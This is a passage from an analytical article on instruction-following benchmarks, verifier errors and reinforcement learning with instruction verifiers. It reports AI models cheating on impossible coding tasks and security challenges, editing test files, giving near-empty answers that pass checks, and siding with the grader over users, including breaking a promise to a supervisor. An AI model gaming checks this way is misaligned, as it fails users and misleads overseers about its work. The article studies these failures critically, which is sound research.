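All six rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with only 40 attempts per setting. If so, the gap between 37.5% and 45% could easily be chance, but the drop from 37.5% to 12.5% probably isn't. The rates also aren't directly comparable with ImpossibleBench's, because the tasks and prompts are different.

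Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum for following instructions on a broader Anthropic test of more than 100 coding tasks, even without extra guidance. But it cheated on more than a third of the impossible tasks when nobody told it not to. A high score for following instructions on ordinary tasks therefore doesn't show what a model will do when it can't pass the tests without cheating.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has no section on impossible coding tasks, and neither do the cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 card reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints, but that result comes from a general audit of its behaviour, not from tests that contradict the instructions.

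*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) covers more companies' models. It tested 22 models on 23 security challenges in which the goal is to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Each model tried every challenge under three prompts. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% honestly. In the other passes, they got the flag in other ways, such as finding a published solution online.

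The strictest prompt included a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating. These challenges could be solved without cheating and the prompt spelled out the rules, so conflicting user instructions don't excuse the models' behavior.

Warnings can also increase cheating, as they did for four models in Kouremetis's study. *Reward Hacking* reports mixed results on impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. An instruction not to cheat cut Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. Anyone who relies on such a warning should therefore test it on the model they plan to use.

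Some newer models may also misunderstand what the rules forbid. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked models about their own attempts to cheat. The models called their actions wrong less than half the time and often described them as allowed. The institute thinks they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. But these accounts are weak evidence, since the models didn't consistently admit the attempts.

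The institute also doubts that cheating simply increases with ability. According to The Decoder, the institute found that how a company trains a model has a substantial effect on cheating. That fits the results for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which cheated equally often by default but responded very differently to the same warning.

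## Is a check written for the instruction itself a better measure?

Unlike a functional test, an instruction verifier checks directly for a constraint the user stated, so a pass is good evidence that the answer met that constraint. It is much weaker evidence that the answer fulfilled the request as a whole, or that the model would follow a different kind of constraint.

### How IFEval marks an answer

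To make IFEval's 541 prompts, Zhou and colleagues added one to three randomly chosen instructions to a simple request, used a language model to find combinations that made no sense and to rephrase the rest, and then checked every prompt by hand. In one prompt, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink in fewer than 487 words. An answer under the limit would pass even if it named the wrong person. Almost any answer would be that short without the instruction, so a pass doesn't show that the limit had any effect.

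To see how strict and loose scoring work, take again the email whose required last sentence is in bold. The sentence is "P.S. I do like the cake". Suppose that the response ends with these two lines:

```
P.S. **I do like the cake**
Hope it helps.
```

Under strict scoring, the verifier looks for the sentence at the very end, finds "Hope it helps." and fails the response. Loose scoring allows three edits: removing the asterisks that mark bold text, dropping the first line, and dropping the last line. The program tries every combination of these edits, including none, and passes the response if any of the eight resulting versions passes:

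$$\text{loose}(y) = \max_{t=1,\dots,8} v\big(T_t(y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the response, $T_t$ is one combination of edits, and $v$ is 1 if the verifier passes the edited version and 0 if it doesn't. Four of the combinations keep the first line:

| Edits | Version ends with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | `Hope it helps.` | Fail |
| Remove asterisks | `Hope it helps.` | Fail |
| Drop last line | `P.S. **I do like the cake**` | Fail |
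| Remove asterisks and drop last line | `P.S. I do like the cake` | Pass |

The other four also drop the first line, which doesn't affect the result. One version passes, so the response passes. That seems right if the user only cares how the email itself ends. But one of IFEval's instructions is that no other words may follow the required phrase, and the loose rule would pass this response even though it breaks that instruction.

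The choice between strict and loose scoring made little difference to the first published scores. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under the strict rule and 79.3% under the loose one.

### What IFBench added

By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues argued that developers had fitted their models to IFEval's 25 types of constraint, and they built IFBench from 58 new ones. They collected some from people who use language models, wrote others themselves, and kept only those that a Python function could easily check.

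Most of the benchmark's 300 prompts add one or two constraints to a real user's message from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its message. The constraints fall into seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Count | Include exactly a given number of numbers |
| Ratio | Write two statements for every question |
| Words | Start each word with the next letter of the alphabet |
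| Sentence | Make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last |
| Format | Put each word on a new line |
| Copy | Copy a given span of words from the prompt |
| Custom | List the start dates of Napoleon's battles in a set date format |

For the custom category, the team wrote the whole prompt instead of adding a constraint to a user's message. In the usual setting, the model receives the request and the constraint together. In the multi-turn setting, it receives an existing answer to the request and has to rewrite that answer to meet the constraint.

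### How often are the verifiers wrong?

When researchers compare verifiers with human raters, they mostly find false fails. In a manual audit of 100 verdicts in *CAPITU* (2026), an instruction-following benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, humans agreed with 92. In the other eight, the verifier had failed a good answer. One of these answers had enough connectives (words such as "however"), but the verifier's word list was missing some of their valid forms.

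None of the 53 passes was wrong. In a sample that small, the true share of wrong passes could still be about 5%, but that is far lower than in SWE-Gate, where a third of the working repairs broke the stated constraint. The fails are less reliable, since eight of the 47 were mistakes. The researchers expect that fixing the verifiers would raise most models' scores by only one or two points. That seems low given eight wrongful fails in 100 verdicts, unless the audit deliberately included more failing answers than usual.

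*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which tests models on up to 20 instructions at once, reports even better agreement. Human raters labelled responses without knowing the verifiers' results, and 18 of the 19 audited verifiers matched their labels every time. The other, which checks for at least two named sources, wrongly failed three of 15 responses. But the raters labelled only 15 to 31 responses per verifier, and a verifier that errs 10% of the time would still get 15 in a row right about one time in five. Also, the researchers had already fixed a verifier that counted the opening line of a code block as a short title.

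Programs that check mathematics answers also err mainly by rejecting correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, often because of their formatting or notation.

The human raters in these audits judged the same narrow property as the program, so even 450 repetitions of one word can be a correct pass. The low error rates show that verifiers detect that property well, but not whether it is what the user cared about.

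### Do high scores carry over to new constraints?

In 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other leading models scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues took the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that models had learned IFEval's particular constraints instead of a general skill. For example, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 satisfied 94% of IFEval's constraints on detectable format but only 35% of IFBench's format constraints.

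Some of that gap must exist because IFBench is harder. The team chose challenging constraints, and nesting brackets five levels deep is harder than putting a title in angle brackets. The same Tülu model satisfied only 7% of IFBench's constraints on individual words, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. A model with no special preparation for IFEval would probably also score lower on IFBench, so the gap alone doesn't measure overfitting.

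Scores have since risen substantially. In May, Ai2 (2026), the institute that created IFBench, listed results from Artificial Analysis with Grok 4.20 at 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1% and GPT-5.5 at 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored between 54% and 59%. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its general index of model ability because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models well enough. It still tests new models on IFBench, and Grok 4.3 now leads its leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%.

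Pyatkin's team published all 58 of IFBench's constraints, with their verifiers, in July 2025, and any developer could have trained on them since. Higher scores are therefore not enough to show that models can follow unfamiliar constraints. Researchers would need a new set of constraints to distinguish general improvement from preparation for IFBench.

It's also unclear why the top score has barely moved since May. The leaders may already be close to the highest score they can get. If IFBench's verifiers fail good answers as often as CAPITU's did (eight of 61, or 13%), even a perfect model would score only about 87%. This is speculative, since the two benchmarks use different verifiers. Artificial Analysis uses 294 questions, so each score near 83% also has a standard error of about two points, and the order of the top few models means little.

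The Claude results show how much a ranking depends on which constraints are tested. Claude Opus 4.7 was more than 20 points behind Grok on IFBench, but its successor, Opus 4.8, satisfied more of the instructions in ANCHOR's coding tasks than any other model tested. ANCHOR's ranking is a better guide than IFBench's for someone who wants an agent to edit only one directory and reproduce a bug before fixing it.

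Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested smaller changes by making ten variants of each IFEval prompt. They reworded the prompt, added a harmless extra constraint, or changed details such as the word limit. A model got credit for a prompt only if it passed all ten variants. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original benchmark but about 78% on this measure, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell by more than half.

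GPT-5's drop alone doesn't show that rewording makes it less reliable, because requiring a model to pass all ten variants would lower its score even if every variant were as easy as the original. A model that passed each variant 95.9% of the time, with its mistakes spread at random, would pass all ten only 66% of the time, and GPT-5 did better than that.

### When the constraint displaces the request

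Yoon and colleagues tested whether leading models that satisfy IFBench's constraints also answer the question. They measured constraint satisfaction with IFBench's own verifiers under loose scoring. To measure response quality, they had LLM judges from three companies (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) rate how well each response answered the request on a scale from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings.

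Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. To check whether these models were worse at answering questions in general, the team also gave every model the same requests without the constraints, and all scored highly on quality. Adding the constraints lowered every model's quality score, with the largest drops among the models that satisfied the most constraints.

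DeepSeek V4 Pro's five-number answer, "No. 0 1 2 3 4", is the clearest case. It received an average rating of 2.00, compared with 9.33 for the explanation the model gave without the constraint.

Based on these results, someone who chooses the model with the highest IFBench score could get worse answers whenever a prompt contains a constraint. This is a more serious problem than an occasional false fail, which slightly lowers a good model's score but doesn't favour a bad one.

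An earlier comparison by Pyatkin and colleagues suggests that the conflict is stronger in some models than in others. They used GPT-4.1 to rate how well four models' IFBench responses answered the request. The correlation between these ratings and the constraint results was most negative for Qwen2.5-72B and most positive for Tülu 3 70B.

### How much of the lost quality is avoidable?

Some constraints are bound to make an answer worse. A one-sentence summary in which every word starts with the next letter of the alphabet won't be as good as an ordinary summary, and the user who asked for it presumably accepts that. Pyatkin and colleagues checked samples for prompts where a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both. But their published list still includes a constraint to ignore all other requests and another not to answer the actual request. A model that obeys either of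 them deserves full marks for following instructions but will get a very low quality score.

Such cases push the results in the direction that Yoon's team found, because the models that follow the most constraints lose the most quality. But the effect is probably small. If all 58 constraints appeared equally often, and following either of these two cut a response's rating from 9 to 1, a model that always followed them would average only about 0.3 points lower. Constraints that merely restrict the answer, such as a ban on explanations, would add to this loss.

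Many of the losses are avoidable. For example, a model can give a useful explanation that contains exactly five numbers. In another example from the same study, a user asked what a Python function does and said not to repeat any word more than five times. The small model Qwen3-1.7B gave a three-sentence explanation that passed the verifier and scored 7 out of 10. After training on instruction verifiers, the model answered with the single word "config", which also passed but scored 1.

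A second objection is that the quality scores come from LLM judges, which have biases. The judges' instructions list depth and creativity among the criteria, so a concise answer may lose points even when the user wanted one. Using judges from three companies guards against the biases of any one of them, but not against a preference for long answers if all three share it. "No. 0 1 2 3 4" is clearly a bad explanation, even without a judge's score, but the overall relationship between constraint satisfaction and quality would be more convincing if human raters had confirmed it.

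These objections affect the size of the quality loss but don't change what the verifier measures. A response gets the same score whether its loss of quality has a good reason or not, so readers need a separate measure of how well the model answered.

### Constraints that no simple program can check

Many requests have no simple automatic check. A program can confirm that a section is in German but not that it explains a tournament's origins. Pyatkin and colleagues list this as a limitation of IFBench and concede that some of its constraints seem contrived because code had to be able to check them.

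*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that covers both kinds. Each of LIFT-Bench's 784 tasks asks for a document on a given topic. In most tasks, the prompt includes an outline and attaches constraints to individual sections. For example, if section 2.1 must be in French, a French paragraph elsewhere doesn't count. Programs check the language, capital letters, emoji and word counts. An LLM judge, Gemma 4 31B, checks the content, tables, lists and code. It reads only the relevant section and rates it from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as a pass.

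One task requires a section on the origins of the Ice Hockey World Championships and the event's importance to the sport. The section must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. A good German text would use "Turnier", so the check for "tournament" rewards worse German. The pipeline that generates the tasks never checks whether a task's constraints conflict, so other tasks may contain similar conflicts.

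The score for a task with an outline is

$$0.1 \times \text{mean(structure)} + 0.9 \times \text{mean(body)}$$

where structure covers the outline and body covers everything else. Goldstein and colleagues write that a response that meets every formatting constraint without being a meaningful document scores close to zero. That is true of one that only reproduces the outline, which is worth 10%. But the body also includes the constraints that programs check, such as language and word counts. If those make up half of the body, a response that meets them and the outline but has no worthwhile content could score 0.55.

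The team tested 17 models. They also ran a set of tasks without an outline, in which every constraint applies to the whole document, as in IFEval and IFBench. Here are the average scores for seven of the models:

| Model | Constraints tied to sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
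| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.61. GPT-5.5 came first and GPT-5 nano last when constraints applied to sections, but the two tied when constraints applied to the whole document. The change in order comes from how the prompt organises the constraints, not from adding a judge, since both kinds of task include judged content. A benchmark that only tests constraints on the whole response could mislead a developer whose users give separate instructions for each part of a report.

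DeepSeek V4 Pro did well on both kinds of task. Although it answered with five numbers on IFBench, it can therefore write substantive documents under constraints, at least when the prompt spells out the content.

Adding a judge widens what the benchmark covers, but it also brings in a different kind of error. Human annotators labelled 305 of the judged constraints. This table compares the judge's errors with those of CAPITU's verifiers:

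| | Good answers it failed | Bad answers it passed |
|---|---|---|
| CAPITU's verifiers | 8 of 61 (13%) | 0 of 39 (0%) |
| LIFT-Bench's judge, reading one section | 6 of 227 (3%) | 45 of 78 (58%) |
| The same judge, reading the whole response | 3 of 227 (1%) | 68 of 78 (87%) |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the judge had harder questions to answer. But the programs were sometimes too strict, while the judge was too lenient and accepted most of the bad answers. *Precision over Diversity* (2026) likewise reports that an LLM judge missed many responses that broke a constraint. It also reports that models trained only on constraints a program could check did better than models trained on a mixture.

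Such a lenient judge also makes models look more alike. If a model truly satisfies a share $q$ of the content constraints, the judge will pass about

$$0.97q + 0.58(1-q)$$

of them. A model that satisfies 80% would score about 89%, and one that satisfies 60% would score about 81%. A true gap of 20 points would shrink to about 8, so when two models have similar scores for content, one may still be much better at covering what the user asked for.

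## What happens when a check becomes the training reward?

Training on a check makes passing answers more common, including any that pass without doing what the user asked. A check that was accurate on a model's original answers can therefore become unreliable during training. Several groups that trained models with instruction verifiers found that the models satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. Rewarding correct mathematics has had more mixed effects on instruction following.

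### How a rare shortcut takes over

Suppose that 99% of a model's answers are serious attempts, and 20% of those pass the verifier. The other 1% have no content, but they all pass. In each round of training, each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its pass rate. If $e$ is the share of empty answers, their share in the next round is

$$e' = \frac{e}{e + 0.2\,(1-e)}$$

| | Empty answers | Pass rate | Serious answers among those that pass |
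|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 21% | 95% |
| After one round | 4.8% | 24% | 80% |
| After two rounds | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| After three rounds | 56% | 65% | 14% |

Before training, 95% of the answers that passed this verifier were serious, so a test at that point would have found it reliable. After three rounds of training, only 14% were serious. The chance of getting an answer that was both serious and passed fell from about 20% to 9%, even though the pass rate tripled.

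The example assumes that serious attempts never get better at passing, but real training improves them too, which slows the spread of the shortcut. If 80% of serious attempts passed, the ratio of empty to serious answers would grow by 25% each round instead of fivefold. Shortcuts should therefore spread fastest on constraints that serious attempts often fail.

A shortcut also has to appear in the model's answers before training can reinforce it. If 1% of answers use a shortcut and the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, the shortcut appears at least once on about 15% of prompts.

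### IF-RLVR step by step

Pyatkin and colleagues developed the best-known recipe for IF-RLVR alongside IFBench. It has four steps:

1. A program takes a request from a public training set and attaches one or more constraints, avoiding pairs that contradict each other.
2. The model writes 16 answers to the prompt.
3. The instruction verifiers check every constraint in every answer, and the program adds up the results.
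4. Training makes answers with above-average rewards for that prompt more likely, and the others less likely.

The reward for an answer to a prompt with $n$ constraints is

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the verifier's result for constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that let developers make some constraints count for more. If both always equal 1 and each verifier returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, an answer that meets three of five constraints earns 3. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the answer deals with the request.

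The fourth step uses a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In its original form, it turns each reward into an advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

When a prompt has one constraint and eight of the 16 answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is about 3.9. So when a constraint is so hard that only an empty answer meets it, training pushes the model strongly towards that answer. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

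For training, the team combined IFEval's constraint types with 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. They made 60,000 to 100,000 prompts for most experiments. Prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than prompts with fewer, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three.

### What the Tülu model gained and lost

The team applied this recipe to an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already learned from human-style preferences:

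| Benchmark | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (answers to general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The IFEval gain is unsurprising because the model trained on the same types of constraint. The IFBench gain is more impressive because those constraints were new to the model, which shows it had learned something about meeting checkable constraints in general. Its success rate on IFBench's word constraints, for instance, rose from 7% to 48%.

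AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. Most of its prompts are ordinary requests without IFEval-style constraints, so the 12-point loss suggests that training also made the model worse on prompts unlike those it was trained on. Some of the loss may reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers. But when Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate IFEval and IFBench responses against the request alone, it also rated the original model's answers higher.

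In one of their examples, a flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and the user asks how far to cut the price to maximise profit. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and at least five uses of "interview". The trained model replied by repeating those five words in bold over and over. Repetition is an easy way to reach the word count and also supplies the keywords and highlights, but working out the price adds nothing to the reward.

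Training with verifiers doesn't always cause this loss. The official Tülu 3 model started from the same checkpoint and had a milder round of RLVR that included mathematics problems. It gained only 1.3 points on IFEval and 3.4 on IFBench, but its AlpacaEval 2 score rose by a point.

### The term that the verifier reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what is missing from the reward. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ an answer. The probability of an answer given both parts of the prompt is proportional to a product of two factors:

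$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x, y) \times p(y \mid x)$$

The factor left out is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises the sum of the two logarithms:

$$\log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term is high when the answer meets the constraints. The second is high when the answer would be a likely reply to the request without the constraints. The verifier reward stands in for only the first term.

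In the earlier Python example, a three-sentence explanation and the single word "config" both meet the constraint, so they do equally well on the first term. They differ on the second, because "config" is a very unlikely reply to someone who asks for an explanation.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which would seem to put some of the missing term back. In theory, the model that best balances reward $r$ against this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

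$$\pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x, c)\; e^{\,r/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Yoon's team used a value of 0.001 in their main experiments. At that setting, one extra point of reward can outweigh a drop in the original probability by a factor of $e^{1000}$. Training stops long before it reaches this optimum, but a penalty that small does little to rule out an answer like "config".

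The second term is only a rough stand-in for response quality, because a likely answer isn't necessarily a good one. But both fell when the team trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B with IF-RLVR. The typical probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given the request alone fell from about 22% to 0.3%, and the model's average quality rating on IFBench fell from 3.98 to 2.16 out of 10. Its answers also shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

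### Five model settings and three released pairs

Yoon and colleagues ran IF-RLVR in five settings to see whether this was limited to one model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality, rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

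Hard constraints are bound to lower quality somewhat, so the team also compared the model's answers to each prompt before and after training. On prompts where the model had failed the verifier and now passed, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the original model had already passed. The original answers to those prompts had met the constraint with higher quality, so the constraint can't explain the 1.26-point drop.

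Quality fell most on constraints about individual words, which were hardest for the original models. Constraint satisfaction also rose most there, and answers became much shorter. We would expect this pattern from the selection example. One user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original model defined all four but left out the symbols. After training, the model answered "!?!? preludes !?!? caprichos !?!? romances !?!? ballads", which passed the check without defining anything.

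The gains barely carried over to requirements that a simple program can't check. AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench use more varied requirements, including some about content. On these benchmarks, IF-RLVR beat the original model in only 14 of 45 comparisons, across five settings and nine measures. It usually helped with format, but ComplexBench's measure of whether answers were useful and factually correct fell in every setting, by 0.7 to 10 points.

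Nine of those 14 wins came from the 18 comparisons in the two settings where the model reasoned before answering. The other five came from 27 comparisons in the remaining three settings. Reasoning may help a model meet a constraint without dropping the request, though two settings are too few to be sure.

The same pattern appears in OLMo 3, a family of models from Ai2 that anyone can download. Yoon's team compared three pairs of released versions, from before and after the RLVR stage. In each pair, the later version satisfied more of IFBench's constraints, but its answers were lower in quality and less likely as replies to the request without the constraints. The comparison shows that the problem can remain after a developer's full training recipe, but not how much of the decline came from the instruction verifiers, because Ai2's training also included other tasks.

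### From 114 words to 18

To track the decline, Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the training set released with IFBench, and every ten training steps examined 200 answers to prompts the model hadn't trained on. The reward was 1 if an answer met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise.

| | Start | Step 180 | Step 390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of answer | 114 words | 28.5 words | 18 words |
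| Answers under 30 words with a reward of at least 0.8 | (not given) | 28.5% | 38% |

Many of these short answers plainly ignored the request, though a short answer isn't always a bad one. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model wrote only "China" and received the full reward. Another prompt asked how many solutions an equation has and required nested quotation marks. The model received the full reward for a long run of quotation marks around rising numbers.

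By step 180, the model's IFBench score had risen by 16 points, while its AdvancedIF and ComplexBench scores had fallen by only 1.8 and 0.8 points. Such small losses are surprising given how sharply the length of its answers had collapsed. The model may have learned to give empty answers mainly to prompts that resemble IFTrain's, and to answer other prompts much as before. If so, a developer who checks for side effects on a few standard benchmarks could miss the problem, although Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score shows that it can spread to other prompts.

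### Do rewards for correct mathematics weaken instruction following?

A reward for correct answers in mathematics doesn't depend on whether the model follows the user's other constraints. It gives the model no incentive to follow them, though it doesn't favour shortcuts around them.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested this with MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with one to three checkable constraints each, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. The best of the 23 reasoning models they tested, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 51% of problems. To find out whether mathematics training was to blame, the team trained four small models with rewards for correct answers:

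| Model | Met every constraint, before | After | Mathematics score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 9.5% | 1.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 10.5% | 13.6 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 8.3% | 18.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 7.9% | 20.7 | 32.6 |

All four declined, but the evidence is weaker than Fu and colleagues suggest when they conclude that better reasoning often makes models less obedient. Only Qwen2.5-7B's drop of 23 problems out of 420 is large enough to take seriously by itself. The other three drops were two, four and eight problems, which could easily be chance. All four models also followed few constraints to begin with.

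The length of the reasoning may be part of the cause. In another experiment, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with different limits on response length. The model met every constraint on 17.1% of problems before training, 19.0% after training with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, and 14.3% after training with a limit of about 8,000. However, the short limit lowered its mathematics score. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 44% to 59%, though it solved fewer problems. So the model could often meet constraints that it otherwise overlooked after reasoning.

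Later work partly contradicts this. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two models on mathematics and tested them on ordinary instruction-following prompts, with 32 attempts at each. Average compliance went up, but the models solved fewer prompts even once:

| Model and benchmark | Change in average success | Change in prompts solved at least once in 32 tries |
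|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFEval | +6.5 points | −9.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

Training can raise a model's average pass rate while reducing the number of prompts it can solve. Imagine that a model passes one prompt on 20 of 32 tries and another on 4. If training makes it always pass the first and never the second, its average rises from 37.5% to 50%, but it can now solve only one of the two prompts. This helps a user who takes the first answer, but not a developer who wants to train on instruction verifiers next, because a prompt with no passing answers provides no signal under GRPO.

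The two studies tested different tasks: MathIF adds constraints to mathematics problems, while IFEval and IFBench mostly add them to everyday requests. Wei's team also tried MathIF and found that gains in mathematics or instruction following carried over only partly to answers that were both correct and compliant. The team trained base models with little or no practice at answering requests, so part of the gain may come from learning to give orderly answers. They ran each training setting only once, so the exact figures could change on a second run.

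Training in the other direction did more harm. IF-RLVR made the models less likely to solve problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, whether they had four tries or 32. Their responses increasingly opened with an answer instead of a step-by-step solution. Which opening the researchers forced the model to use affected how often it found the right answer.

Wei and colleagues also give direct evidence that, as in the selection example, training mostly selected from what the models could already do. At the points in a response where training had changed next-token predictions most, between 89% and 99% of the trained models' top choices had already been among the original models' top three. IF-RLVR also made some rare choices dominant at the very start of AIME answers. On average, the original models had given the first token that became most likely a probability of only 1.9% in one case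 and 0.4% in the other.

Training a model to follow instructions doesn't have to lower its mathematics scores, however. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained the model Command R7B only on instruction-following prompts, with a language model grading each answer against a checklist. Scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points. The reward, the model or the training data could explain the difference from Wei's result. In *Instructions are all you need* (2025), reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores by 6.1 and 7.3 points on two unfamiliar instruction-following benchmarks, but lowered its scores on some general ones.

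Models are especially poor at following instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to think in. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) reports that open reasoning models comply less than 25% of the time on ReasonIF, a benchmark of such instructions. A reward for the final answer gives no credit for following these instructions, but the low compliance rate can't show that the reward caused the failures.

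### Do models learn to side with the grader?

Besides making answers worse, training on a check may change how a model decides what to do. If a model writes code that passes the tests and suits the user, nobody can tell from the code whether the model would still write code that suits the user if the grader (the program that assigns the reward) rewarded something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer `for` loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used comprehensions:

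$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants them, users don't}) - R(\text{users want them, grader doesn't})$$

If the rates are 80% and 20%, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. The researchers could have stated the preferences in the prompt, but models sometimes recognise that as a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, took the contrast for a test, so it wrote code in the users' style.

The team applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps among the other three changed relatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents. This shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems and on a coding task that involved keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on a set of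 programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

The researchers also used the promise task to test honesty. In it, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. This time the documents described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, with OpenAI's leadership wanting the opposite. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

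| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint did keep its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested only that case would have thought the late checkpoint more trustworthy. Scores from instruction verifiers could mislead in the same way if a model obeys constraints mainly when it expects a program to check them.

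The researchers also show a transcript in which a user asked a late checkpoint for an odd number. Data attached to the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even one. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

Results from two more models link this tendency to rewards from functional tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both models on coding tasks with such rewards, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. After this training, the gap in favour of the grader over users rose from 29 points to 83 for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 0 to 7 for Kimi K2.5. Because both models learned to cheat, it's unclear how much of the increase came from test-based rewards and how much from cheating successfully.

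The "users" in the invented documents are programmers around the world, not the person who wrote the prompt. The coding results therefore show whose style preferences a model follows when nobody has told it which style to use, which is a weaker finding than disobedience to an explicit instruction. The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so their percentages don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

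## Can rewards be designed to track the whole request?

Several research groups have added a second signal to the verifier reward, so that an answer gets a higher reward when it also addresses the request. These designs prevent much of the loss of response quality that plain IF-RLVR causes. In direct comparisons, they usually raised constraint satisfaction much less than plain IF-RLVR did. Some of this difference does not hurt users, because part of plain IF-RLVR's gain came from answers like the single word "config".

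### Adding a reward model

The simplest approach is to bring back the reward model, the kind of model that imitates human preferences in older training methods. Pyatkin and colleagues used one to score every answer that passed at least one verifier. If $V$ is the verifier reward and $S$ is the reward model's score, the final reward is

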